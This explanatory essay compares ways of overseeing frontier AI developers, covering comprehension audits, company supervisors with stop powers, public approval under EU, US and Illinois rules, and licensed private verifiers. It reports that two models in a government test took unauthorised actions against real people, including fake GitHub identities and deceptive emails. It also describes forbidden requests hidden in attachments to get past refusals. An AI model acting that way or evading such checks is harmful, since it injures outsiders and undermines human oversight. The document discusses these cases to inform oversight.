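Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits per quarter a modest budget, which seems fair for a company with thousands of staff. But 17 audits are nearly certain to find a failure only if 25% of the company's work would fail an audit. If only 5% would fail, the chance of finding a failure drops to 58%, so the auditors would also follow up warning signs.

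The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half of them, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits for the same 99% chance. Auditing the same team repeatedly would also add less information than the formula implies, since its projects probably share the same weaknesses. A single failure doesn't show how common failures are, so it is a reason to investigate further, as the scheme does, but weak grounds for shutting down a department.

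### The evidence that people are reviewing less closely

To find out whether human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects, covering 2,135 public repositories that belong to 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before they become part of a project, and counted only reviews and comments that people made within eight weeks.

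By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use. This is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter nearly tripled, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

People still reviewed roughly 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, about the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors rather than number of changes. The clearest decline was in reviewers' comments, which fell from about 4 per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to 1.8 on changes with no detected AI use and 1.4 on AI-assisted ones by June 2026.

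The study separately considers 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, usually a sign of heavy automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the share fell much less, typically to 40%.

The drop in comments per line probably exaggerates how much less reviewers are doing, because changes have become longer and the line counts include files that software generates automatically. In the study's totals, the average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Comments therefore fell by roughly a quarter per change, compared with more than half per line. Reviewers still comment, but they do seem to be looking less closely.

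Comments are also an indirect measure of what Bodkin and colleagues care about, because a reviewer can understand the code without commenting, or comment only on its formatting. Open-source projects have different incentives and review processes from research inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The study gives a reason to worry about understanding but no evidence that comprehension audits would improve it, because no company has tried them.

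The proposed first trial wouldn't settle this. Two outside auditors would spend three months at a company conducting 22 audits, the number the table gives for a 90% chance of finding a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting the time needed to set up access. The company would promise to review and respond to the findings, but not to restrict anything. The trial could show whether auditors can do the job without taking too much time or money, and how often they agree. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the trial couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy. It also couldn't show whether a company would obey a failing grade in the week before a launch, which is the main thing skeptics of the scheme want to know.

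### A supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control in a way that excludes most current oversight. They say control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish doesn't have control by this definition.

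They distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which is the ability to monitor and stop the machine. Technical control is advancing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for halting jobs covers every research job in which a model produces output, and cuts off that output if the system itself breaks down. But such a system doesn't protect the public unless someone with the right information and no stake in the launch has the authority to order its use.

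Their first reform is to name an owner for each important decision. Before the company acts, it records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it. It adds the outcome later. The supervisor reads the full record and the public gets a summary. The summary names any executive who overrode a warning, but the supervisor keeps the name of the person who gave the warning confidential.

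In the invented case, the record would show that the auditor reported a gap in how the model handles attachments, which executive released the model anyway, and why. The record also has to cover earlier choices, such as which tests the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor, because the important decisions may already have been made by launch day. Each AI agent the company leaves running would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

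The second reform would put an independent supervisory team inside each company. The team would have the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to embedded evaluators, plus independent funding and the authority to halt actions on a short, published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the list cover starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment).

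Most disagreements would not lead to a stop in work. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The companies would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor. The person with authority to stop work would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

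Each company would also publish a governance map showing who holds each power, who can override them, and who must be told of an override. The proposal doesn't settle who should be able to override a supervisor's decision to stop work. The supervisor would have a real veto if only the outside body could override a stop, but if the chief executive could do so by publishing a reason, the supervisor would only have the power to demand a written answer.

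The outside body's form is also unclear. In the main proposal, it administers the common fund, hears disputes that the board hasn't resolved, and is the only body that can extend an emergency stop. But the outline for founding it describes five to seven people who judge companies' published statements about who holds control. The outline states that this group is not a regulator and has no power to stop anything. A group that meets every six months to assess documents is poorly equipped to decide at short notice whether a training run may resume, so the two roles probably need separate bodies.

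### Publication, then a contract, then a law

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to introduce these reforms in stages, and for now they ask companies only to publish. A company can release its governance map and start its decision records without anyone's agreement. It would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long it took to check. Every answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used a stop nor tested one in this way should say so.

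The next stage is a contract that gives the supervisor the power to stop work. Much of the difficult drafting remains, but the paper lists what such a contract has to settle:

- what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts
- a short emergency stop, which only the independent body can extend
- a fast right of appeal
- publication of every override, with a name and a reason
- a record of the occasions when the supervisor decided not to act
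- fixed terms for supervisors, and a waiting period before they can take a job at the company

The stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't be held back alone. The final stage is legislation, with licences, compulsory reporting and penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company that could lose years of work to a stop may withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They hope that investors, insurers and cloud providers will make supervision a condition of doing business, but expect this to bind only companies that are already willing.

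Publishing first is sensible because it takes little effort, reveals nothing about a company's technology, and would quickly show which companies have no good answer. But competitors give up so little by publishing partly because publication doesn't stop anything. The paper collects fifty older examples of people checking one another, from football referees to the testing of coins, to argue that institutions often begin with one small rule. It presents these examples as illustrations, and they don't show that publication usually leads to a power to stop work. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

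### Letting any employee call a halt

Auditors can't be in every meeting, so some proposals would let ordinary staff start a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse designed the most detailed version in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks).

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would contact one designated person, whose job would be to stop the run. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the employee would have to justify the pause to the teams responsible for compliance and risk. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government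 official within a few more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case.

A spy or a disgruntled engineer could misuse the power to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which would then be reviewed quickly, but prefers an immediate halt because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours. Requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond the first hour limits the damage from sabotage. This seems a reasonable compromise if pauses are rare, since an hour's delay matters little to a run that takes months. An employee who could repeat the pause every morning would be a bigger problem, so a private company would want a rule against that.

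Toyota lets any worker on a production line pull a cord to stop it without being punished, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who challenge decisions in AI companies. But the law in other dangerous industries is often more cautious about who may stop work. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that in California's oil refineries any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and the workers, but only a court can force the employer to act.

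The same paper describes a chemical leak that killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte in 2014. Control room staff had received several alarms and misread them. Giving more people the right to stop work helps only if they recognise what they are seeing, which somewhat supports pairing staff pauses with comprehension audits.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a company that obeys its auditors may fall behind one that has none. Bodkin and colleagues reply that leaders have their own reasons to want staff who understand their work, and that binding standards for all competitors would be the strongest protection. The first reply is weak, because leaders already have those reasons and, on the paper's own evidence, attention is declining anyway. A better answer is to activate the stops only after several companies have signed. This removes the disadvantage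 of going first, but it delays the scheme until the most reluctant company it needs is ready.

Auditors could also block safe research. Bodkin and colleagues limit this risk by auditing only a sample of the work and by not asking staff for explanations that nobody could give. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on short stops and quick appeals, and concede that any threshold will sometimes be too strict or too lax. These measures deal reasonably well with occasional mistakes, but they help less with a shared component, where one failing grade could delay every team that uses it.

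Giving auditors this power could be much more disruptive if poor understanding is already normal. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. If most of his colleagues work the same way, the first quarter of honest audits could reveal failures across the company, and its leaders would have to choose between halting much of their research and lowering the standard. Supporters can rightly say that such a company ought to slow down, but it would also have the strongest reason to abandon the audits. Some researchers would avoid the dilemma by having AI systems review the work instead. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate. They want to require human understanding until someone makes a strong safety case for doing without it.

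These schemes could also produce scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. In comprehension audits, the team shares responsibility, and the company is not allowed to discipline anyone or mark them down for a poor answer. This rule is good but hard to enforce, because everyone will know whose meeting delayed the launch.

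Rosenbacke and colleagues want to name people, mainly those with the power to decide. They would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on outcomes. Executives judged on outcomes might behave like surgeons who refuse the sickest patients to protect their death rates. The researchers admit that their approach only reduces this problem. Naming an executive who overrode a warning is still fairer than letting the blame fall on the engineer who wrote the code.

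The hardest objection is that the supervisor could cost a company billions by stopping too much work or endanger the public by stopping too little. The common fund helps, since no single company could punish a strict supervisor by cutting its pay, but the companies could still do so together. The founding outline for the outside body caps each contributor's share at 20%, so it needs at least five funders, and there aren't many leading AI developers. Investors could contribute too, but they also profit from releases.

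When asking who supervises the supervisor, Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that "there is no last checker, only the next one". They would publish the outside body's funding, decisions and mistakes, and have someone review its decisions not to act. This would make failures easier to see, but people at risk from a model that the supervisor should have stopped, unlike a company that is wrongly stopped, would still have no right of appeal under the contract. They are not parties to it and had no say in choosing the supervisor.

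## The view that a public authority should decide

A contract between AI companies and a supervisor gives no rights to people outside it. For this reason, supporters of the third position want a public authority to decide whether a system may go on the market, to order repairs, and to make the final decision on disputed findings, subject only to the courts.

Part of their case concerns who may impose risks and losses on others. A developer that releases a dangerous model puts strangers at risk without asking them, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) treats such harm to third parties as a reason for government to intervene. Stopping the release, however, may lose the company a lot of money for the safety of people who aren't even its customers. An auditing firm has no obvious right to demand that, however good its tests are, whereas a legislature has that right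 and can delegate it to an agency within limits. Governor JB Pritzker made a similar argument when he signed Illinois's AI law in July 2026, saying that without rules a handful of companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

Public authorities can also compel evidence. A private auditor whose client withholds records can complain, refuse a favourable opinion or resign. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the EU's AI Act, has stronger powers. Under amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, its inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help them, with police if necessary. The right of entry ends at the EU's borders, so inspectors could seal an office in Dublin, but at a laboratory in San Francisco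 they would have to rely on orders for access and the threat of fines.

A company that disagrees with an authority can go to court, where judges can examine the authority's reasons and overturn its decision. A public rule also binds competitors from the same day, so nobody has to wait for enough companies to sign a contract.

No authority represents everyone at risk. Officials in Brussels answer to Europeans and officials in Washington answer to Americans, but a failure in a widely used model could hurt people in countries that have no say over either. Still, a national authority represents more of the people at risk than a developer's board does.

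### Which audits officials should run themselves

These arguments support public control over the decision more than they support public auditing, since an agency could base its decision on evidence that private firms had collected. Stein and colleagues examine which parts of the work a public body should keep. They compare nine mostly American auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including the certification of airliners, the approval of medical software and the auditing of company accounts.

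An audit can be divided into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies did more of the work in all three steps when information was sensitive, checking a company's statements was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and third parties could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials do much of the work at every step. In audits of radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors.

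Advanced AI meets these conditions more fully for some audits than for others. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need partial or full access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary use of the model.

In the hypothetical case of a model two weeks from launch, a private firm could put forbidden requests in attachments and count how many the model answers. Officials might be better suited to test whether the company's second system catches attackers within an hour, because details of that system would help anyone trying to evade it.

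Public auditing is more practical because there are few leading AI developers. An agency could plausibly know each of them well, which a food agency can't do with every restaurant. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of staff for this, as oversight of nuclear safety and the life sciences does. They call this a rough first approximation.

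Their evidence shows how existing regimes divide the work, but not whether that division is good. They assume that audits go better when the type of auditor suits the industry, and don't measure how many faults each regime caught or missed. The comparison therefore suggests that public testing of the riskiest models is normal by the standards of other dangerous industries, but doesn't show that such testing improves safety.

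### Approval before release

A government can audit a model without having any say over its release, so many people who favour public authority also want developers to need the authority's approval before releasing a model. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed something similar to a US Senate subcommittee, an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. Vietnam applies a version of the idea to particular uses of AI. According to the law firm Cooley, Vietnamese law requires high-risk systems to undergo assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment, and again after significant changes.

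In the hypothetical case, an approval rule would delay deployment while the engineers and the auditor argued, giving the company a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly.

Setting a deadline for the agency's decision is difficult. If a model counts as approved whenever the agency misses the deadline, a developer can get approval by submitting more paperwork than the agency can read in time. But if a missed deadline counts as refusal, a hiring freeze at the agency could halt deployment across the industry. A reasonable compromise might be a fixed period that the agency can extend once, with published reasons, after which a court can order it to decide.

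Updates are also harder to handle for AI than for aircraft, because an airliner's design stays much the same for years while developers adjust their models constantly. An agency could not keep up if it examined every change, but if it examined only the original version, its approval would soon cover a product it had never examined. Vietnam's rule about significant changes is a sensible start, but somebody still has to decide which changes are significant.

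### Expertise and delay

Governments have begun testing frontier models themselves, which weakens the most common objection to this view, that officials don't understand the models well enough to rule on them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

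So a public body can test the strongest models and recognise alarming behaviour. The same episode counts against public testers, because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and outsiders bore the consequences. The institute is now building new network controls and live monitoring. Private testers made comparable mistakes that summer, which suggests the work is hard for public and private testers alike.

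An authority doesn't need to employ every expert it uses. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the amended Act lets the AI Office bring in outside auditors. But the authority needs enough knowledge of its own to notice when an expert is wrong or too close to the company being audited. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build that knowledge by doing audits. This seems right, because an agency that only reads other people's reports will struggle to question them.

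Delay is a more serious problem. While the White House was drafting its June 2026 order on testing models before release, some industry officials wanted to cut the government's access from 90 days to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days, which looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take.

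European procedures can be slower still. If a national authority suspects that a company has broken the AI Act and asks the AI Office to step in, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. By the end of those four months, our hypothetical developer's model would have been out for fifteen weeks.

Officials could reduce the delay by starting their tests during training and finishing them on the final version. They would then already know the model when the company wanted to launch it. Nolan writes that the American government instead told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This saves officials from testing a model that will change, but it means that they find any serious fault when the company has the least time to fix it.

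An approval rule would still delay some harmless releases, and an agency, like an auditor with a veto, would get more blame for an accident than for a late product. Such delays are easier to justify for a few of the most capable models than for every chatbot, so the rule's threshold matters as much as its deadline.

### What European authorities can do

The AI Act gives European authorities wide powers to correct or remove AI systems, yet it makes few developers ask anyone's permission before release.

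Articles 43 and 44 cover assessment before sale. Developers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, may need assessment by a notified body, and a developer can avoid this by fully applying official technical standards. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the product's existing approval procedure. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer that could already rely on standards instead of an outside assessor may still do so if the standards it applies also cover the Act's requirements for AI.

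When a notified body approves a system, it issues a certificate. Under Article 44, which the 2026 amendments did not change, a certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system. The notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the developer doesn't correct the fault in time. The developer can appeal that decision.

The amendments also introduced a narrow form of public approval. The Commission is now responsible for assessing a high-risk system before sale if the system needs an outside assessment and runs on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) from the same company. The Commission has to delegate the testing to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and charges the developer a fee. It can withdraw the delegation immediately if the notified body does the job badly.

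None of this keeps a system off the market yet. The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 43 and 44, but until those dates notified bodies have no binding requirements to assess systems against. The EU said it postponed the requirements because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin will be exempt unless the developer significantly changes the design, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

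Articles 79 to 82, which have applied since 2 August 2026, deal with systems that turn out to be dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 79* summarises the main procedure. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, evaluates a system that seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

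Article 80 lets an authority challenge a developer that has classed its own system as not high-risk. Under Article 81, the Commission decides whether a national measure is justified when other countries object to it.

The European Commission's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are dangerous anyway. The authority must still order the company to remove the risk, within a period it may set. A developer that has passed its assessment can't use the certificate as a complete defence. This keeps the final judgement about danger with a public body, even where a private firm did the audit.

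Until the requirements for high-risk systems apply, national authorities can use these powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency duties. A new ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including general image generators whose developers haven't taken reasonable precautions.

The AI Office, rather than national authorities, oversees most chatbots and other systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company. The office sends the company its preliminary findings and can then order it to comply by a set date. A company that ignores the order faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. The company can also offer commitments, which the office can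 make legally binding. The office must publish these decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Articles 90 to 93 apply to general-purpose models, not to the products that companies build on them. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 91* and *Article 92* let officials demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Officials can also evaluate a model to investigate a suspected systemic risk, without first showing that the developer's documents are inadequate.

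Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply with the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But developers don't have to wait for the Commission before they release a model. In the invented case, the AI Office would have to hear about the gap in the safety component, then consult a board of national representatives, request access and give the company time to respond. The launch would almost certainly come first, and the Commission would have to decide whether to act against a model that a bank and many other customers were already using. Withdrawing a model is much more disruptive than delaying its release, so officials will probably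 prefer to negotiate safeguards.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It has also drafted procedural rules that would let it inspect a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission does not appear to have ordered the withdrawal of a leading model by early December, since such an order would have been widely reported. Four months is a short time for a first investigation, so we can infer little from this about how willing the Commission is to issue such an order.

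### Voluntary testing in the United States

No federal body in the United States has general power to block the release of an AI model. A June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

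Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. The 30 days are a maximum period of access, not a waiting period. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a company may release its model before the government has finished testing it.

The president could not have created a general veto by signing an order, because an agency normally needs authority from Congress to forbid a private company from releasing a product. Congress has granted such authority for some products. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep some medical software off the market, whether or not it uses AI. Officials might try to stretch older laws on exports or emergencies to cover a general-purpose model, but the developer would probably challenge them in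 court.

On 4 August 2026 the administration presented the finished framework to leading AI companies, which agreed to it. Nolan reports that the government doesn't plan to publish it. According to press accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. It doesn't appear to cover models that anyone can download. While the government tests a model, the company's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to it, which is stricter than most proposals for formal approval.

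Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Tech Times suggests that cooperation could give a developer credibility with federal agencies, banks and hospitals. If enough customers expected the government's tests, a developer that skipped them would lose business, and a voluntary review would begin to work like a compulsory one.

### Political misuse

An authority that can block dangerous models could also block models from companies that have annoyed the president, or rush approval for companies he favours. Delaying a model with a few months of extra questions would do much the same damage as refusing it.

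The American framework has already drawn complaints of this kind. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer models from the large firms that were involved. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants to move oversight from the national security agencies to a civilian one. She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to set up a civilian-led federal framework.

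Some of these critics want less government involvement and others want more, but their complaints are mostly about secrecy. A company can't show that officials treated it unfairly if it hasn't seen the standard they applied. The June order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If an official quietly advises a company to hold back a model, the company may have no formal decision to appeal.

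A statutory veto would give officials more power over releases than an informal review, but it could also make that power harder to use arbitrarily. European law requires the AI Office to show a company its preliminary findings, give it access to much of the file and publish the decision. Congress could add similar protections to an American approval law, along with public criteria and a fixed deadline.

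Even with those protections, a developer that wins in court after a year may have lost its market by then, and an agency can abuse its discretion while following every procedure. Governments also have a stake in the outcome. The June order includes a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and makes it national policy to promote AI, and several of the departments running the tests want to use the models themselves. An administration in a hurry to beat its rivals might approve a model that a cautious company would have held back. A public power to approve models should therefore add to, not replace, the developer's own duty to refuse a dangerous release.

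### Illinois makes audits compulsory

There is no federal law, but three states have written their own. Only Illinois requires audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

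The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may insist on security measures such as having the auditor read documents on site.

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that requires a published safety framework, including whether the company has followed that framework and how good its internal controls are. The auditor reports any material deviations and may recommend improvements, but doesn't have to state whether a particular model is safe to release.

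The company receives the report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The officials who enforce the law could therefore know less than the auditor about the most serious findings.

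An adverse report does not trigger a repair order or a delay. The company must have the audit but may reject the auditor's recommendations. However, the attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes false statements about that framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. No one else can sue under the Act.

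Unlike a voluntary framework, this makes a company's safety promises enforceable. But $3 million is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. A company can also still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could avoid some penalties by promising less.

An audit report may hurt a company more in court than the penalties suggest. Cooley warns its clients that such reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in other lawsuits, and suggests reviewing how legal privilege applies to the audit process. This risk gives companies a reason to fix what auditors find, but also to let lawyers manage what auditors are told, which supporters of advisory audits fear will happen if audits are binding.

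From 1 January 2027, a developer above the revenue limit must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This provision looks more like a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. Operating without a statement can cost the company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

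In the invented case, the Illinois auditor might arrive months after the launch. If the company's framework required it to review its safeguards before release and it had not, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the executives might have complied with the framework if they had held the review, read the outside auditor's warning and decided to launch anyway.

California and New York have similar laws but don't require an audit. Like Illinois, they require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and their attorneys general enforce these duties. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They add that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI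 developers.

The Illinois law would let developers follow a federal standard instead if the state recognised it as equivalent, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the federal standard would have to require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. The voluntary tests in the June order would not qualify.

### Four powers compared

The table shows what public authorities could do under these rules in December 2026 and gives later dates for powers that had not yet taken effect.

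| Authority and subject | Require an audit | Order remediation | Block release | Withdraw from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and national authorities, high-risk AI systems | For some systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, though most of the requirements don't apply yet | Where the law requires a certificate, from the same dates; authorities can also ban systems that break the Act | Yes, with the same limit |
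| European Commission, general-purpose models | It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | Yes, with fines for refusal | No approval needed, but it can restrict a model's availability | Yes, from the EU market |
| US federal government, frontier models | No, testing is voluntary | No general power | No general power, though regulators can block some products, such as medical software | No general power |
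| Illinois, large frontier developers | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties | No, though operating without a disclosure statement brings a fine from 2027 | No |
| California and New York, large frontier developers | No | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties | No | No |

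## The view that licensed private verifiers should decide under government supervision

Agencies struggle to hire people who can test advanced AI models, while the private firms that employ such people have no public authority. Supporters of the fourth position therefore want private verifiers to examine developers and tell them what to fix. A government would license the verifiers and decide what they have to achieve.

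*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the most ambitious version of this view. Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. They first published the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2.

### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark start from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislatures and agencies can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, so they usually leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies concerned. But those details often involve choices about values. An international standard on bias in AI, for example, offers statistical measures of discrimination, though judges and juries normally decide what counts as discrimination. The public can't read many of these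 standards for free, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them.

In their alternative, a government sets outcomes and leaves the methods to private regulators. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Companies and non-profits apply for licences as regulators by showing that their methods achieve these outcomes. Every developer has to hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. The government keeps checking the regulators' results and can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to a licence.

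The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, not strictness, because they all have to meet the same public goals. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in tools that governments are unlikely to build. For instance, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from every vehicle and use machine learning to spot risky driving. One firm could hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to each country's goals.

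### A developer that refuses a repair

The invented case of the model two weeks from launch shows who would hold each power in such a market. Suppose the government requires models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden requests. (A Chinese standard already sets that threshold and also limits refusals of acceptable questions to 5%.) The developer chose its verifier a year ago after comparing fees and testing times. The contract gives the verifier access to the model, and the government has authorised the verifier to impose requirements and collect fines.

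The verifier finds that the model answers most forbidden requests when they arrive in an attachment. The model might still meet the official target if the government's test set contains only typed requests, so the verifier needs the freedom to set its own stricter tests, which Hadfield and Clark would allow. The verifier orders the developer either to fix the component or to launch with attachments disabled, and to submit the model for another test.

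The developer refuses because it trusts its second system to catch attackers. The verifier can fine the developer and, if that fails, stop verifying it. Without a licensed regulator, the developer would be breaking the law, but only the government could enforce that law with penalties or a court order.

A developer that receives an adverse finding might also hire another verifier that week. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be fairly easy, because otherwise the verifiers wouldn't really compete, but switching is also the easiest way to escape such a finding. One solution would be for unresolved findings to carry over to the new verifier, which could close them only by publishing its reasons.

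American courts might not let a private verifier make the final decision. FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from doing so until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. An AI developer could bring the same challenge against a verifier that tried to shut it out of the market. If the challenge succeeded, serious disputes would go to a government agency.

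Governments would also struggle to tell good verifiers from bad ones. Car crashes are common enough for a government to compare accident rates, but engineered pandemics are so rare that the clients of a careless verifier and a careful one would probably both have caused none. Hadfield and Clark suggest stress tests, in which officials might try to break into systems that a regulator oversees. This seems the right approach to rare disasters, but it requires officials who can attack a frontier model, and a shortage of such people is one reason for using private verifiers. The government would at least need fewer of them than if it tested every model itself.

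### Voluntary verification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025) proposes optional verification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that opt in. In exchange, these developers would get protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models.

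In the invented case, the developer could lose its certificate and the legal protection if it refused the repair, but it could still launch the model. Ball's verifiers could therefore withhold a favourable opinion, which is a weaker power than a veto. How much weaker depends on the courts, because the certificate would be very valuable to a company that expects to lose large lawsuits but would have little value if judges rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do.

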